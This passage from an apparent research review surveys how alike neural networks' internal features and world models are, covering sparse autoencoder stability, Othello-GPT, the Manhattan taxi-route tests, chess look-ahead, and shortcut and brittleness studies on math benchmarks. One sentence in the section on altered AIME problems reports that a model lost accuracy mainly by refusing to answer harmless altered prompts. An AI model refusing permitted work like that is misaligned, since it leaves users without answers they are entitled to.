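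These scores show that one list of features can describe four models with little loss, but the same list might not have emerged from each model separately. The training objective favours sharing because each model's feature strengths must also reconstruct the activations of the other three. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may partly reflect this effect. Better evidence comes from models added later. They kept the dictionary frozen and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model, and reconstruction was almost as good as with a dedicated dictionary. Even so, a common description of the models' activations does not show that the models carry out the same computations on them.

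### Do models become more alike as they improve?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that neural networks' representations converge on a common statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when one network learns from text and another from images. Tests of the hypothesis usually compare how models arrange a set of items, such as pictures and their captions, rather than comparing individual features.

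One measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each item, the researcher lists the k items with the most similar activations in each model, then calculates the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both models. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 items. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the similarities between all the items at once, and a high score means the overall arrangements match.

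Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on the global measures without being more alike. With a fixed number of items, the score that unrelated models get by chance rises with the number of dimensions in their activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

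To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items in one model so that they no longer corresponded to those in the other. They recalculated the best match after each shuffle and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards global convergence largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances to those neighbours differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other.

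Their correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the way the correction treats the best match over layers can remove the global trend, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be simply between local and global structure. The link with capability is also narrower than the hypothesis suggests. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models have more similar representations only by the nearest-neighbour measure.

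Even if models' representations converged completely, we would learn little about their mechanisms. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) note in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that the months of the year form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Yet Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does not use its circle to add months. Several models can thus share a representation even though at least one of them does not use it for the task it seems suited to.

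### The same model with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one to make the matched features as similar as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both.

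By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that another run would find the feature. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active.

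If two dictionaries for the same model share fewer than half of their features, a similar disagreement between dictionaries for two different models may come entirely from the method used to build the dictionaries.

The autoencoder's settings make a large difference. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries at each of three settings on Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if both other dictionaries contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

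| Features active at a time | Features in regular use | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

Unused features explain only part of the collapse in the last row, because only about 16% of regularly used features were stable at that setting.

The amount of training data also matters, and a dictionary can reconstruct accurately even when it was trained on too little. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on less data. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of the features matched, rising to 29% after 50 million.

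Unstable features appear to be less important, at least in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on it and estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers compensated by removing four times as many of them as stable ones. This still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

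### Can a subspace be universal when single features are not?

Two dictionaries can describe the same part of the activation space without sharing a single feature. Suppose the relevant activations vary in three dimensions. One dictionary uses the three axes as its features, and the other uses these directions:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The directions in the second set are also perpendicular to one another, and they span the same space as the axes. But none of them has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis, so a count of shared features using the usual threshold of 0.7 would be zero.

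Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of a shared subspace in GPT-2, where the main directions of variation among one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of dictionaries from other seeds. In an artificial dataset where they knew the true features, autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features. However, the effective dimension of the GPT-2 subspace is about 60% of the whole space. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so some of the agreement between seeds would arise by chance.

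Lim and colleagues expected features with many close neighbours in the dictionary to be less stable, since a crowded region should give an autoencoder more freedom to choose different directions. Instead, if one picks a stable and an unstable feature at random, the stable one has the closer neighbours about 82% of the time. The matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the next-best matches hardly correlated at all. So the stable features are mostly genuine matches, not directions that passed the threshold by chance because their region was crowded. The results don't settle whether the unstable features are different descriptions of a common subspace.

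Lan and colleagues looked for shared features in different models by pairing each feature in one model with the feature in another that was active on the most similar tokens. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually only about 20% of the pairs remained.

The study compared the arrangement of these features in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds combinations of directions in the two models' feature spaces along which the paired features line up. A score near 1 means one arrangement closely matches the other after rotation and stretching. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is stricter about distances, and gives a high score if features far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For middle layers of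 Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero.

These features therefore span similar subspaces in the two models, but the distances within those subspaces are much less similar. Lan and colleagues kept only pairs of features that responded to similar words, so the scores do not apply to the 80% of pairs they discarded. Two Gemma models are also not a demanding test of universality, since they have the same developer and tokenizer.

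Several dictionaries, and probably several models, can thus share a subspace even when they don't share many of its individual features. This is a reason to test sharing across tasks by moving the contents of a whole subspace, as Feucht and colleagues did between sums and calendar questions. Their formula gives the same result for any set of perpendicular axes that spans the same subspace, so the outcome does not depend on how a dictionary would divide it. Lindsey and colleagues' language swaps partly avoid this dependence because they replaced groups of features. The count of 20 multilingual features out of 27 and the feature atlases that some auditors use do not avoid it, because another seed could produce a different list of features.

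## Board games and street maps: one model of the world or many local rules

Board games are useful for this debate because researchers know the true state of the game after every move. If a network that predicts moves has an internal model of the board, researchers can check that model square by square. They can make similar checks with street maps and planetary orbits, but mostly not with ordinary text.

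Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses it for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Other researchers also expect the network to use that state consistently, including in situations and tasks that were not in its training, and a network can have such a representation without doing this.

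### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Each move was a token such as "A4", and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours. The best-studied version learned from random legal games, so it predicts legal moves rather than good ones. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), its top choice is legal in 99.94% of positions.

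Li and colleagues could read the board from the network's activations, but only with nonlinear probes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, such a probe is a small network that might itself be computing the board from the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by changing the labels. Linear probes classified at most 75% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, but 99.6% as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move.

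Let s be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when s × t = +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot multiply s by t, even if the activations encode both.

To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues edited it by adding the "mine" direction for an opponent's square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In Li and colleagues' earlier experiments, edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been recalling a memorised game.

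### Local rules that add up to a board

In 2024, other researchers examined individual neurons and concluded that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small region. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite this rule from an early layer:

*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

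"Theirs" means belonging to the player who has just moved. The rule is a reasonable guess, because a disc placed at the end of a row often captures the discs next to it. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, and the move at A4 may have been legal because it captured discs along a different line. Other parts of the network then have to correct the result.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically, using decision trees with up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. They also ablated the neurons for a particular line that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 8% of those where a different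 line did. The rules therefore affect the moves they describe, but other parts of the network usually support the same move.

Othello-GPT thus seems to use a bag of heuristics to compute a coherent representation of the board. The edits show that its predictions depend on this representation, and the neurons suggest that no single procedure computes it. Finding a world model, at least in the weaker sense of the term, is therefore not evidence against heuristics.

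*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, challenges the heuristics account. Its author listed rules for flipping discs, kept only the neurons that matched the rules relevant to a given move, and set the others to their averages. This predicted the network's flips no better than averaging all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons counted as matches. The author tested only one set of rules and warns of a possible bug. The thesis also found a mechanism closer to one general operation than to a list of local rules. Attention heads roughly copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square.

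A second objection is that the rules may reflect Othello-GPT's limited number of layers rather than a tendency to learn heuristics. An ordinary program would update the previous board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight. It therefore has to work out many flips in parallel, before it has determined who owned the discs.

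A legal move in Othello must trap a line of discs. That rule is short, but a network that examines the whole board at once needs a separate check for each square, direction and length of line, or 960 checks for the 60 playable squares. Neurons that carried out these checks would look like hundreds of unrelated rules, even though a few lines of code could generate all the checks. Local rules may therefore be close to the best method available to such a shallow network.

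However, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it identifies the complete board. It may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few empty squares remain.

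To study sharing across tasks, Chawla and colleagues trained one transformer on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. Directions that encode the board in one game worked almost as well for editing the network's representation of the board in the other as that game's own directions did. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 handled cases where the two games' rules conflict. In positions that fit both games, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network placed on moves legal in just one game. Steering the circuit could change that share to 68% or to 1%. The network therefore represents the board in mostly the same way for both games, whatever mixture of rules it uses to compute that representation.

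### Taxi routes with detours

A network can predict legal moves without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

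They therefore tested longer continuations. Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow exactly the same continuations, a requirement they call compression. Two that lead to different states should differ in the right continuations, which they call distinction. One of their measures is

distinction recall = (true distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing) / (all true distinguishing continuations)

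A continuation distinguishes two states if it is possible from only one of them. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it assigns every step a probability above 1%.

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One transformer learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always chose a possible next turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints.

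In the detour test, each turn had a fixed chance of being replaced by another possible turn, chosen at random. A route to the destination always remained. The last four columns give the share of valid routes at different detour probabilities.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
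| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Each turn in this test had a 1% chance of a detour, although Quanta Magazine described the test as blocking 1% of the streets. Shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so detours would disturb roughly a third of them. The first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. A linear probe could still identify the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time, so being able to read a location from a network does not show that the network can navigate from it.

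The network trained on random walks is harder to classify. It failed half the compression tests but handled detours well. The compression test is stricter than most journeys require, because a single wrongly allowed difference between two routes to the same state gives a score of zero. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the network's routes had streets with impossible directions and connections that would have to pass over other streets. A map reconstructed from true routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

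The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests, but the version trained on championship games usually treated openings differently even when they led to the same board. Replacing some of its moves with other legal ones quickly led it to produce illegal games.

### Orbits and the force of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a more demanding test. A network that has learned the right world model should easily learn new tasks that depend on the same state. They trained networks further on small sets of examples from such tasks and examined how the networks generalized to new inputs. A network with the right world model should give the same answer for inputs in the same state and be able to give different answers for inputs in different states.

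A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the transformer's force predictions, and it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

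The strange formulas show that the network had not applied one law of gravity to all the samples. They are not a reliable description of what it did instead, since the program has to return a formula even if the answers follow no simple law.

When Othello networks were trained further to output the full board, they often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves, which is all that the original training required. This need not contradict the accurate probe results, because a network may represent the whole board but use only part of that information when it learns a new task from a few examples.

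*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure on orbits to the training set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added some noise during training.

The new networks' representations then depended on how much of the orbit they received. When the networks received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they received only the last two, the probes recovered the force better than the dimensions. The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so a coherent model of orbits need not be Newtonian.

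The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

[r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

where r(t) is its position at time t. Any network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two must therefore contain nearly everything a linear probe needs to find the force. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so they did not show that their networks would apply Newton's law to new tasks.

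### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

The best evidence for something more general than local rules comes from networks that choose good moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that receives the current board and treats each square as a token.

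"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations at h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved there.

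The researchers changed each puzzle slightly, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched the activation for one square from the changed puzzle into the original and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), fell. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move would land, averaged only 0.55.

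One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting this single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

These results show that Leela uses information about future moves in some positions, but not how it finds those moves. The puzzles were unusually tactical, and the effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, whereas a search would compare several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers alternative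 lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. Whether a network searches matters to an auditor because a search needs some standard for comparing outcomes, and the auditor might find a goal in that standard.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but later layers shifted towards safer play. Of the solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice. Steering the network away from safer play recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Leela appears to combine a fairly general mechanism with a rule of thumb that can override it.

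Sokoban provides clearer evidence of a repeated procedure. The player of this puzzle game pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move may make the level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that can reapply the same layers at each time step. It had an internal plan that influenced its actions and predicted them about 50 steps ahead. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps, and the network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. The researchers also extended the network to much larger puzzles than those it was trained on.

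Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the network's method. The network has a grid of activations for each direction, and a high value at a location means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. Learned weights extend paths of high values forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while negative values mark obstacles. Each step is a local rule, but the network applies the same rule repeatedly across the board until the parts form a plan. No one has shown that the bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT is organised in this way.

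### Depth, training data and the kind of test

A network's design seems to explain some of these differences. The Sokoban network can reuse its rules at every location and time step, while Othello-GPT must fit its computation into eight layers and learn separate weights for different squares. Leela receives the board as input, so it can use its layers for other computation.

Training data probably matters as much. Random walks and random games take a network through unusual states and bring it to the same state by many paths, so rules that work only on typical sequences fail more often. The taxi experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the random-walk network was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes (1.5 billion parameters against 89 million) and had about 40 times as much data. But size alone can't explain the difference, because the network trained with altered street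 lengths was as large as the random-walk network and handled detours worst.

The conclusion can also depend on the test. Probes and edits give evidence for a world model in Othello-GPT, detours give different results for the versions trained on random games and on championship games, and new tasks reveal weaknesses that the other tests miss. Detours and new tasks are more informative for predicting how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations, while probes and patching are better for finding out why it fails.

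Large language models differ from these specialised networks in ways that could favour either account. They have more layers and can write out intermediate steps, which lets them use earlier results as later inputs. But they have to model far more than one game, and Jenner and colleagues caution that their chess results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested some language models directly, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. When two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

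GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies. Researchers could give a current model the same facts in different orders, or replace one step of its plan with another permitted step, and check whether it still reaches valid conclusions. They could then patch the model's representation of the situation from one version into the other to test whether both versions use the same internal state.

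## Shortcuts that work in training and fail elsewhere

A neural network can do well on every test that resembles its training data and still rely on a feature that fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but it could only guess when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned where the shapes appeared instead of what they looked like.

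A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right answer on the training distribution using a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Unlike an overfitted rule, which fits the training examples but fails even on new examples of the same kind, a shortcut still works on those new examples, so researchers can detect it only with examples that differ systematically from the training data. In the star problem, people expect shape to matter, but position predicted the answer just as well in the training data.

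A shortcut also differs from an approximate heuristic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that 36 + 59 is near 92, it is off by 3, but larger numbers have larger sums everywhere, so the estimate should be about as good on unfamiliar problems. The position rule was perfect in training and worthless afterwards. The difference is whether P(y | c), the probability of the answer y given the cue c, stays the same when the data change. This probability may be well below 1 but stable for an approximate heuristic, while for a shortcut it may be close to 1 in training only because of how someone collected the examples. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that learned to call skin lesions malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in its training photographs of malignant lesions.

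### Judging meaning by word overlap

The best-known example in language comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A classifier could get this right without understanding either sentence, by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. But it would then also wrongly answer that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

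McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this rule worked in MNLI, a standard training set. It gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs of sentences and the wrong one for 261, so

P(implied | all words overlap) = 2,158 / (2,158 + 261) = 0.89

In about half of the exceptions, only the first sentence had a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could handle these by keeping its original rule and adding a second one about negation, which is one way a bag of heuristics can grow.

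The researchers then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs with complete overlap. The first sentence implies the second in exactly half of them, so overlap doesn't help predict the answer. They tested four classifiers trained on MNLI, including one based on BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four had done well on MNLI's test questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right when overlap predicted the right answer, but mostly less than 10% accurate when it didn't. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

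BERT probably had the information it needed to do well on HANS. In earlier work it had done well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the problem. So the test showed which rule the classifier used, but not the limits of what the network could represent.

### Five small kiwis

In one math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

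This problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on altered school mathematics problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses that change the calculation, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

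| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores the most. The extra length alone cannot explain this, since o1-preview coped with two additional relevant clauses but lost 15 points when a single irrelevant clause was added. For some models, even including eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

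The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated this part of the study with 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write Python code to do the arithmetic, which suggests it had trouble calculating. Gemma-2b improved when the worked examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem, so it may have been losing track of them. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. However, Długosz and colleagues did not study irrelevant clauses, which caused the largest losses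 in the original study.

### Later models on altered problems

Newer models' scores fall only slightly when just the names and numbers in a question change. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, found a drop of 1.3 points for GPT-5 and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they also rewrote the story around the same calculation, the drops rose to 7.6 and 6.7 points. Part of this increase arose because they discarded many rewrites on which three older models all agreed, judging that these were probably easy. The remaining questions were therefore harder than a random selection.

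In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or arranging the text in a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost about half, but most of its drop came from refusing to answer altered prompts rather than from failures of reasoning.

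Some of the 13 alterations mixed in the text of a second problem, but the instructions said which one to solve, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model will recognise an irrelevant clause without being told. The kiwi problem in *GSM-Symbolic* does test this, and open reasoning models still had trouble with similar clauses in early 2026. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that these models lost 14 to 20 points on problems in Bangla, while ordinary models lost up to 41.

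### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and also write the wrong poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, define a keystone as a small set of questions S that exposes every human misunderstanding. If f is any way in which a person might interpret the concept, and f\* is the correct way, then

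f(x) = f\*(x) for every question x in S implies f = f\*

A language model may misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would. If so, it can answer the keystone correctly and still misapply the concept. The researchers call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When their definition was correct, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify 50%, and failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

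GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it did not rhyme. In a separate test, models had to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and later say whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy, since DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but failed half of the editing tasks.

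If defining a concept and applying it depended entirely on the same mechanism, success at one should predict success at the other much better than it did in these results. But applying a concept also requires other abilities. To finish the poem, a model has to find a word that rhymes with an earlier line and makes sense, so it could fail even if it used the same representation of rhyme for both tasks. The researchers also had no human comparison group and relied on their own judgement that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors.

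These rates come from older models and are a poor guide to current ones, but a correct answer in one setting can still be misleading about performance in another. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict what short programs will do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 99% of the time on the inputs from an existing benchmark. On new inputs to the same programs, GPT-5.2 lost about a fifth of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro lost none. The new inputs were evidently not too hard, and the two models differed much more than their original scores showed.

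### From brittle behaviour to a bag of heuristics

It is tempting to reason that a general procedure would ignore changes that don't affect the answer, so a model that stumbles over them must be using narrow rules. But a model can have a sound procedure and fail to apply it to the right problem. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

P(correct) = P(chooses the right calculation) × P(calculates correctly, given that choice)

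Suppose a misleading clause lowers the first probability from 0.95 to 0.60 while the second stays at 0.98. Accuracy then falls from 93% to 59%, even though the model calculates as well as before. Naganna and colleagues' repairs across formats suggest that many of Llama-3-8B's failures on reworded sums happen this way.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) traced the effect of irrelevant clauses in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. They found that the model removes story details by layer 22, selects the operations by layer 36, brings in the numbers at layer 40 and then computes the answer.

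To find the stage at which the model fails, they wrote two versions of each problem, one with a misleading clause and one that mentioned the same number in a harmless description. They took cases in which the model failed only on the misleading version, and replaced its representation of that question with the one from the harmless version. Up to layer 22, this raised the probability of the right answer to its level in the harmless version. By layer 36, the replacement made little difference, so the model must have chosen the wrong operations between those layers.

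The researchers identified 297 attention heads in this range that affected whether the model started to use the misleading clause. Disabling them reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on ordinary problems that the model had solved, and 91% of the resulting errors were wrong or missing operations. Disabling the same number of heads elsewhere left accuracy at 98%. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that worked against the misleading clause corrected 51% of the original failures, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads. The model therefore uses much of the same machinery to plan ordinary solutions and the wrong ones.

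This is good evidence that brittleness alone does not show that a model uses separate rules for separate problems. But it does not show that the planning stage is a general procedure. Those heads might choose operations by rules such as "subtract a quantity that follows the word 'but'", in which case the orderly stages would contain a bag of heuristics. The heads' separate roles are also not entirely clear, since doubling the output of those that promoted the misleading clause also corrected 33% of the failures.

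Scores that hold up when questions are altered are no easier to interpret. A model that relies on narrow rules will do well on altered questions if its rules cover the alterations. For example, the taxi-route network trained on random walks handled detours but did not reliably treat equivalent routes alike. *GSM-Symbolic* has also been public since 2024, so later models may have learned from problems like those in it.

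### Many simple passes

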